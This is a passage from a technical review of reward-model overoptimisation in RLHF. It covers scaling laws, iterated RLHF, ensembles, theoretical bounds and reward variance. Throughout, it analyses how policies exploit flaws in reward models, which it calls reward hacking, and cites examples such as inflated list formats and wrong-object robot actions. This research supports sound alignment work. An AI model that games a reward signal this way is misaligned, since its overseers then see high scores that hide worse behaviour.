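The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. If $\beta$ were zero, the gold reward would rise linearly without limit. With independent normal noise, it would rise almost linearly for best-of-n, because $m_n$ grows almost in proportion to $s$. So $\beta$ roughly measures how far a real reward model departs from the noise model.

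Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at a distance $s = \alpha/2\beta$ from the starting policy, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $s = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The reinforcement-learning curve is probably wrong very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n curve is better supported. Gao and colleagues chose its form using runs of up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

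The results therefore contradict the third prediction but support the first. As reward models got larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every size, so only $\beta$ differed, and with larger reward models the policy could move further from its starting point and reach a higher peak. Under best-of-n, halving $\beta$ without changing $\alpha$ would double the height of the peak and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

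This supports the view more strongly than the noise model alone does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger reward models had less of the kind of error that causes overoptimisation, as well as less harmless noise. A developer might have feared that improving a reward model would remove only the harmless noise. Gao and colleagues think the decline in gold reward comes mainly from outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, and they read the fall in $\beta$ as a steady improvement in robustness.

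The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This evidence is limited because the experiments compared only two policy sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), an overview, still cites them for both findings. It also reports that, when policies were trained directly on preferences without a separate reward model, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

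### Is it accuracy or size?

Larger reward models usually predict held-out labels better, but size is not the same as accuracy. More labels also make a reward model more accurate without changing its size, so Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels too. With a reward model of 12 million parameters, more labels gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly with the number of labels than with model size.

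Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Their average loss on held-out pairs was barely better than the 0.693 from guessing, and optimising against them achieved little. In a follow-up experiment, training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686. Going over the same comparisons four times gave 0.684 and made no difference to the gold reward, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantially better gold reward. The gold reward improved when the reward model predicted new labels better, and extra training alone made no difference.

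Gao and colleagues also tested something close to the noise model's second prediction. They hypothesised that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and training data. If so, a developer could measure robustness without running any optimisation. They plotted each reward model's loss against the gold reward that best-of-n reached with 1,000 samples, and found "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

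This is a modest conclusion, and the experiment's design favoured the hypothesis. All the reward models shared an architecture, learned from the same gold model and saw outputs from the same policy, so they probably made similar mistakes. Reward models from different developers differ in all these ways. The gold reward at 1,000 samples is also little guide to where gold reward peaks or how steeply it falls afterwards. Loss also differs slightly from accuracy because it depends on the size of the score differences as well as their direction. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy and found reward models that depart clearly from the noise model's curve.

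Experiments of this kind are also limited because the gold model is the true reward by definition, so the results leave out every case in which human labellers choose something they would not want on reflection. A reward model that predicted such labels perfectly would still pass the labellers' mistakes on to the policy.

### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the question of data, for which the 2022 experiments had produced no clean law. They began with theory. Suppose that the true rewards of possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that all we know about them comes from $M$ comparisons. A policy that moves a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point then cannot gain more than

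$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Both limits have an intuitive explanation. A policy that stays within $K$ can only concentrate on the better outputs to a certain degree, and this caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Meanwhile, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. We know nothing about the rest, and the best of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above average. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can get within a constant factor of this bound, even if the labels are noisy.

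They then ran a larger version of the gold-model experiment. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 real users' prompts, and they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on these labels. The predicted relationship explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the true gain. It held across reward model sizes, with and without noise in the labels, and for both best-of-n and a second method that reweights the policy's outputs by their scores.

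A theory that treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws, using imperfect comparisons, describes current reward models well. It partly supports the view that accuracy protects against exploitation, because it implies that more preference data allows more optimisation. But this benefit grows extremely slowly with the amount of data. Doubling the largest possible gain requires quadrupling $\log M$, which, taken literally, means going from a thousand comparisons to about a trillion. The theory suggests that $K$ should grow in line with $\log(pM)$. Optimising much less than that leaves some of the available improvement unused, while optimising much more risks overoptimisation.

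### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Collecting more labels on the starting policy's outputs mostly trains the reward model on outputs that the optimised policy no longer produces. In iterated RLHF, developers instead collect new preferences on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, optimise the policy again, and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied whether this removes overoptimisation or only postpones it.

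Their judge was a gold model with 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters produced pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters on the labels. They then trained the policy against this reward model for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

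The version that worked best trained each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original weights each time. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and the gold reward at a given KL divergence rose. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive there. Reward models with 160 million parameters did better than the smaller ones, in line with the earlier findings on size.

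Part of this improvement could come from having four times as many labels by the end. But Wolf and colleagues also tried training each reward model on only the newest labels, which kept the number of labels the same in every round. This was somewhat less effective than using all the labels, but still much better than a single round. So the improvement depended on which outputs were labeled as well as how many. The policy was protected by the reward model's accuracy on the kind of outputs the policy had begun to produce, which a test set built from the original policy's outputs would not measure.

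Restarting the policy each round also mattered. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, runs that had overoptimised badly often failed to recover, even though the reward model had since improved. Improving the reward model therefore does not necessarily undo what the policy learned from an earlier, less accurate version.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds. Gao and colleagues had predicted roughly this pattern of diminishing returns from their curves. If the same total distance $s$ is split over $k$ rounds, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, their formula for reinforcement learning has an extra term, $\beta s \log k$, so the fourth round adds less than half as much as the second. This prediction matches the later result only loosely, because it assumes that each round continues from the last, while the best procedure in the later study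 starts afresh. They also expected that iteration would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which affects $\alpha$ rather than $\beta$.

Wolf and colleagues still found some overoptimisation after four rounds in every version they tried. They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, since averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring outputs. In every round, the two distributions moved closer together at first, then apart again as the policy produced outputs unlike those the reward model had trained on. They separated fastest in the first round, but retraining did not eliminate the separation.

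## The view that accuracy on a test set cannot rule out exploitation

Preference accuracy is an average over a fixed set of outputs, so rare outputs have almost no effect on it. Optimisation makes high-scoring outputs more common, including any that score highly by mistake, so a mistake that barely affects accuracy can end up in most of what the policy produces. Accuracy also gives every wrong ranking the same weight, although *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do not harm training.

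People who hold this view can accept that more accurate reward models are usually better, but they claim that no score on a test set, however high, shows that a reward model is safe to optimise.

### A rare flaw

A reward model could score every output correctly except for one bad kind, which makes up one in 10,000 outputs and gets the highest score. For example, the true reward of ordinary outputs could follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the bad outputs have a true reward of −5 but a score of 6.

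This reward model ranks a pair wrongly only when exactly one of the two outputs is bad, which happens in about 2 pairs out of 10,000, so its accuracy is 99.98%. A test set of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no such pair, in which case the measured accuracy is 100%. The test set would need about 15,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

But best-of-n sampling picks a bad output whenever it draws one. The table compares the result with that of a 70%-accurate reward model whose errors are independent, normally distributed noise, as in the previous section's model.

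| Samples per prompt | Chance of drawing a bad output | True reward, 99.98% accurate with the flaw | True reward, 70% accurate with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 3.9% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −1.7 | 2.3 |

Under the flawed model, the true reward peaks at around 400 samples and then collapses, while under the noisy model it never falls. But the flawed model is still the better choice up to more than 1,000 samples per prompt, which is more than most people would draw. The example shows only that accuracy doesn't indicate where the collapse begins, not that accuracy is useless.

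Reinforcement learning can reach the flaw without drawing thousands of samples per prompt. A policy that produces only the bad outputs has a KL divergence of $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats from the starting policy, and some of the runs by Wolf and colleagues went past 200. A KL penalty helps, but its effect changes sharply with its strength. The best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's score, and then rescales. Suppose the bad outputs score one point more than all the others, which score the same. The bad outputs then make up 1.5% of what the policy produces when $\beta = 0.2$ and 69% when $\beta = 0.1$.

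*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the general version of this. It compares the best policies for the proxy reward and the true reward under the same penalty, and finds that the difference in true reward depends on the exponential of the reward model's error divided by $\beta$. Errors that are harmless under a strong penalty can therefore dominate under a slightly weaker one.

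Something similar happens with real reward models. *CriticHack* (2026) studies visual reward models for robots. One failure it tracks is a robot acting on the wrong object. It measures accuracy as the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. At least three quarters of the failures were of other kinds, and successes outscored those more than 90% of the time. Even if the reward model were no better than chance at telling successes from wrong-object failures, its overall accuracy would be at least 80%. Optimisation then turned many of the other failures into successes and many into wrong-object failures. Because the success rate went up, a developer who checked only accuracy and success would not have noticed the new wrong-object failures.

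*CriticHack* explains that, under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average of the outcomes it competes with. A failure can therefore become more common without getting the top score, as long as it scores better than the policy's usual output.

### Can an imperfect reward model be unhackable?

One might hope for a reward model that is imperfect but whose errors an optimiser can never exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

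$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is a policy's average reward. If there is no such pair, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

A proxy reward is unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers the true reward. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, over the set of all policies, this happens only in two uninteresting cases. Either one of the rewards is the same for every policy, or both rank all policies in the same order. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies with a nearly optimal proxy reward, or to policies that act almost deterministically.

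Perfect pairwise accuracy isn't enough to meet this standard. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3. It ranks every pair correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1. A policy that gives the worst answer half the time and the best answer half the time averages 1.5 on both. Moving from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

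The example also shows how strict the definition is. An optimiser that continued would reach the best answer, where both rewards are highest, so the temporary loss may not matter. It matters more when a KL penalty stops the policy partway. A reward model could then rank the answers to every prompt correctly but exaggerate the differences between them on some prompts, and the policy would use up its limited KL divergence on those prompts.

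Unhackable proxies do exist if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only two of the rooms is unhackable in their sense, because no plan that scores higher on it is truly worse. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. They prove that any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition, which excludes sets where the policies' behaviour varies along only a single line. Even when an unhackable proxy exists, training on human preferences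 may not find it.

A hackable proxy also need not lead to hacking, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* uses a narrower definition. It requires the true reward to end up below the starting policy's, and it covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on that policy's outputs. The reward model with the rare flaw is hackable even under this definition. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.994 with the true reward, but the policy that maximises them has a true reward of −5.

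In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that as n grows in best-of-n sampling, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that these are the only possibilities for any bounded true reward, but this seems to need a further assumption. If outputs with fairly high scores are good, those with very high scores are bad, and those with the highest scores are good again, the true reward rises, falls and rises again. The pothole question from the experiment by Gao and colleagues, where the top answer got worse and then better, looks like such a case. We therefore can't conclude from a fall in true reward that the peak has passed, or from a rise that the reward model is sound.

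### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for large $t$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least one point. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million once in a million outputs, the gain is at least as large and the KL divergence falls below 0.00003 nats. Continuing this way gives policies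 with arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors, the true reward barely changes, because the policy behaves as before nearly all the time. With a normal distribution, raising the average score by one standard deviation requires a KL divergence of at least half a nat.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. This extends the normal-noise model's conclusion to a wider class of errors.

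To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal. They then searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one they found would have been a poor target for a policy, because producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. They conclude that errors are probably light-tailed in these models, although their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

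Kwa and colleagues suggest that, even if errors are light-tailed, the true reward could have fallen in the experiments by Gao and colleagues because the errors aren't independent of quality. Independence is the more important assumption for our question. The rare flaw described earlier is bounded, so it has no heavy tail, but it still ruins the policy because the error occurs on the worst outputs.

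Errors that average out to zero at every level of quality can also limit how much a policy improves. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The reward model is exact except on outputs within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The highest scores then come almost entirely from outputs in this range with large positive errors. The better outputs in the range need a smaller error to reach a high score, so the true reward should approach one standard deviation above the average. Further optimisation then adds almost nothing, although much better outputs exist. Kwa and colleagues conclude instead that the optimised policy ends up no better than the starting one.

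The theorems about heavy tails show that bad policies with a high proxy reward and a low KL divergence exist, but not that training with reinforcement learning would find them.

### Outputs the data barely covers

Errors can also come from the preference data. Rashidinejad and Tian (*Sail into the Headwind*, 2024) study methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model.

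Their first example has three possible outputs. The dataset covers the best one well but barely covers a poor one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick the worse of two outputs 27% of the time when the better one's reward is one point higher. These choices average out over many comparisons. But if the poor output appears in only one comparison, no others can offset a wrong label, and DPO can learn to produce that output often.

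Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, in such cases, the policy has at least a 10% chance of falling short of the best achievable one by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 10% is roughly the chance that a rare output appears exactly once, about 37%, multiplied by the 27% chance of a misleading label. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because a larger dataset can contain other outputs that appear only once. A test set drawn from the same source would contain these outputs just as rarely, so the error would barely affect the measured accuracy.

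Their second example is the reverse of the first. The initial policy is already as good as it can be, but a good output appears rarely in the data and loses its comparisons by chance, so training makes the policy worse. They call the two cases Type I and Type II reward hacking. The second is not reward hacking in the sense used so far, since the policy avoids a good output instead of exploiting an inflated score, but the cause is the same.

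A penalty for moving away from the initial policy doesn't prevent either case. It discourages outputs that are rare under the initial policy, but both cases arise from outputs that are rare in the data. If the data came from other models, those outputs can be common under the initial policy.

### Equally accurate reward models under optimisation

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models with the same accuracy behave differently when a policy optimises against them. They pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave them 25 reward models that differed only by chance. They repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and writing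 summaries that are faithful to their source.

The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Under best-of-n sampling, however, each reward model gave its top-ranked outputs much higher scores than the other models gave them, and the difference was largest between models from different pretraining runs. Two such models ranked different outputs first among the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Larger reward models differed in the same way. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning, the reward models' scores for the policy's outputs increasingly diverged, especially under a weak KL penalty.

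This is called *underspecification*. The training data determines how a reward model scores outputs like those in the data, but its scores on other outputs depend partly on chance. Test accuracy measures only its scoring of outputs like those in the data. The experiment is good evidence that equally accurate reward models have different errors for an optimiser to exploit. It is weaker evidence about how much these differences matter, since two different winners out of 16 could be equally good.

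If reward models' errors differ by chance, combining several models should cancel many of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tried ensembles of five, and used a larger reward model to judge the results. With best-of-n on the Reddit summaries, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's outputs 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

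Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further, and the judge's score sometimes fell while the proxy reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models. With separately pretrained ensembles, it happened only at the smallest size, which was also the least accurate. This gives some support to the view that more accurate reward models are harder to exploit. Scores from a second judge, a prompted language model that had not seen the preference data, showed more overoptimisation than the first judge's scores.

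The ensembles did nothing to prevent some habits. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Summaries trained to be faithful became short and left out numbers, which made it easier to avoid false statements. In each case, all five reward models gave higher scores to the changed outputs.

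Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got more encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model as the judge, and in some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training pairs. Their reward models had accuracies between 60% and 75%. Taking the lowest score from five of them, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, removed overoptimisation under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. With noisy labels, the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty, but a single reward model needed one 20 times as strong.

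One of the two studies relied on a gold reward model, which can't reveal a flaw that it also rewards. In the other, Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and the copying by looking at the outputs.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain why ensembles help only up to a point. As an ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be with the average of all the reward models that could be trained the same way. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ here is the number of models. Averaging removes errors that vary from model to model, but not errors that the models share. Suppose five reward models each had a rare flaw like the one above. If the flaws affected different outputs, a bad output would score 6 with one model and −5 with the other four, and its average of −2.8 would make it harmless. If all five had the same flaw, its average would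 still be 6.

### How low the error has to be

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if a reward model's expected error on the data distribution is low enough, the optimised policy is close to the best one even in the worst case. But they also prove that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a bad policy. Similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

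Both results can be true because "low enough" depends on the rarest outputs. A simple case shows how. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the reward model's error, and let every output have a probability of at least $p$ in the data. Suppose the policy ends up at the output with the highest score instead of the truly best one. It can lose no more than the errors on these two outputs combined. Together they contribute at least $p$ times that sum to the average error, so

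$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

In the rare-flaw example, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.0011, but $p$ is at most 1 in 10,000, so the bound is at least 11 points and offers no protection. For whole texts, $p$ is far smaller. The high-scoring sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a probability of about $10^{-582}$ under the language model they used, and no reward model will ever have an average error that small.

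The bound is so weak because it allows the policy to go anywhere. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a more useful one for best-of-n sampling, which can't easily reach outputs that are much rarer than 1 in $n$. They measure the error $\varepsilon$ as the square root of the average squared error on the starting policy's outputs. Part of the loss shrinks as $n$ grows, because a good output is more likely to be among the samples. The other part grows, and up to a constant factor it is at most

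$$\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

They also show that the loss can be about this large. In the worst case, all of the error falls on outputs with a combined probability of about $1/n$. The error on those outputs is $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, and best-of-n finds one of them about 63% of the time.

A reward model with random noise and an accuracy of 90% has an error of about a third of the standard deviation of the true reward. With 1,000 samples, and ignoring the constant, the formula guarantees only that the loss is at most about 10 standard deviations, which is more than three times the entire gain from a perfect reward model. The noise model predicts a loss of only 0.16 standard deviations. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 standard deviations would require an error of about 0.003 standard deviations, which for random noise corresponds to an accuracy of 99.9%. The best image reward model in the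 earlier comparison reached 85.4% on its most favourable test set.

Even 99.9% accuracy would be no guarantee unless we knew that the errors were random, because pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the quantity the theorem depends on. The reward model with the rare flaw is more than 99.9% accurate, but its error in this sense is 0.11, because squaring gives great weight to a few large mistakes. With 1,000 samples, it loses almost 0.8 standard deviations.

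For policies trained with a KL penalty, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the reward model's error, but the constant can be very large. If scores lie between −1 and 1, it is at most about 7 for a penalty of $\beta = 1$, and at most about 5 billion for $\beta = 0.1$. A typical reward model may do far better than these limits. Still, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid depending on average error and on how well the data covers good outputs. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound for best-of-n that stays finite however many samples one draws, but it depends on the reward model's largest errors, which a test set can easily miss.

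A developer can also change the optimiser instead of the reward model. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when a policy concentrates on rare outputs. If a policy produces only outputs that made up 1 in 10,000 of the starting policy's, the KL divergence is 9.2, but the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000. With a well-chosen penalty, their method's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible, and drawing more samples doesn't weaken it. In their tests on school mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n as the number of samples grew, but it didn't fall under their method. The guarantee still requires a reward model with a low error on the starting policy's outputs. When the preference data comes from another source, Rashidinejad and Tian show that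 a related training method with a chi-squared penalty can fail in the same way as DPO.

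## The view that a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Two studies challenge the expectation that the more accurate of two reward models will train the better policy. People can hold this expectation even if they doubt that test accuracy makes a reward model safe. One study reports that language models did best with reward models of middling accuracy. The other proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Neither result necessarily involves reward hacking, because a policy can also end up worse by learning too slowly.

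### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that call for long answers. They trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, all based on Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. The reward models' accuracy varied with how long they had trained.

| Quality | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
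|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, as policies using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They scored the results with three separate reward models, the judges in the table. For all three qualities and all three T5 sizes, they report that the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model. They show this only in three-dimensional surface plots and don't state how large the advantage was, so it could be large or negligible.

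Their explanation is that highly accurate reward models overfit, which makes the policy generalise worse, while moderately accurate ones give rewards better suited to the task. But they measured accuracy on test data, where overfitting in the usual sense would lower it. The most accurate reward model could still have been worse at judging the policy's outputs, but the study didn't measure accuracy on those.

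Chen and colleagues also compared the reward model that trained the best policy with the most accurate one. The table shows how the first differed from the second.

| Quality | Average reward | Variability of reward | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Factuality | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Completeness | Lower | Higher | Higher |

Neither overoptimisation nor slow learning alone explains the results for relevance, factuality and completeness. If the most accurate reward model had caused overoptimisation, its policy should have moved further from the starting point than the others, which happened only for relevance. If it had caused slow learning, its policy should have moved less, which fits factuality and completeness.

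The design also makes overoptimisation hard to detect. Chen and colleagues stopped any run whose KL divergence passed 20, to limit reward hacking. They evaluated the policies at regular intervals but plotted the best-performing ones, which would hide a later fall in the judge's score.

Chance could also explain the result, since the listed settings include only one random seed. If there were ten equally good reward models for each quality, the most accurate one would come first only one time in ten. If the results were also independent, it would come first in none of the nine combinations of quality and policy size about 39% of the time. The judges add further noise, because they are barely more accurate than the best reward models they were meant to assess. The study is therefore weak evidence that accuracy does harm, and it doesn't show that accurate reward models are easier to hack.

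### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a clearer mechanism. It depends on *reward variance*, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the outputs a policy $\pi$ actually produces for a prompt $x$:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

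Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no reward variance. Reward variance also depends on the policy, because the same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient of the average score:

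$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Each output contributes to the gradient in proportion to how far its score is from that average, so the gradient is tiny if all the likely outputs have nearly the same score. More precisely, the length of the gradient is at most a factor that depends only on the policy, multiplied by the square root of the reward variance.

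For example, suppose a policy gives three answers, A, B and C, equally often, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. One update takes each answer's score minus the average score, multiplies it by the answer's probability, and adds the result to the answer's number.

| Reward model | Scores of A, B, C | Accuracy | Reward variance | Average true reward after one update |
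|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0, 0.5, 1 | 100% | 0.17 | 0.555 |
| Squeezed | 0.495, 0.5, 0.505 | 100% | 0.000017 | 0.501 |
| Misranked | 0.5, 0, 1 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.530 |

The average true reward starts at 0.5. The spread and squeezed models rank the answers identically, but the squeezed model produces only about a hundredth of the spread model's improvement. Even the misranked model, which wrongly ranks A above B, does far better than the squeezed one.

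With small updates and no KL penalty, the policy trained on the squeezed model follows the same path as the one trained on the spread model, but 100 times more slowly. With a KL penalty, more training would not close the gap. At a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the best possible policy gives answer C 99% of the time with the spread model but only 35% of the time with the squeezed one.

Multiplying the squeezed scores by 100 would solve the problem here. It helps less when a policy learns from a few sampled outputs, because it also amplifies the noise in the gradient. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that such scaling didn't change their results. GRPO rescales automatically by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Squeezing all of a prompt's scores by the same factor therefore has essentially no effect on it. The division can also magnify meaningless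 differences, which may cause hacking in image training.

### A perfect reward model that teaches slowly

Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average is over the training prompts and the starting policy's outputs. If the reward variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy reward. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small, which prevents rapid growth.

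Their next theorem compares two reward models for a simplified policy like the one in the example, with a separate adjustable number for each output. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to achieve a given improvement, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training achieves it quickly. The accurate model's scores are very close together. The inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good output and low scores to all the others, which it can rank in entirely the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. The policy still improves quickly because it only has to learn to produce that one output. The time this takes is inversely proportional to how often the starting policy produces the output, so training is fast only if that policy is already somewhat competent.

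A more general version of the theorem shows that good and bad teachers exist at almost every level of accuracy, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models tend to be bad teachers. Razin and colleagues say that more accurate reward models are usually less susceptible to reward hacking. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

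*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) builds on this result by proposing to increase the variance of a reward model's scores while preserving their average and order.

### Testing the theory

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold judge. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying how much of the training data came from the policy's own outputs rather than from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of answers. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking correct. They put all the scores on a common scale before training the policy.

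| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
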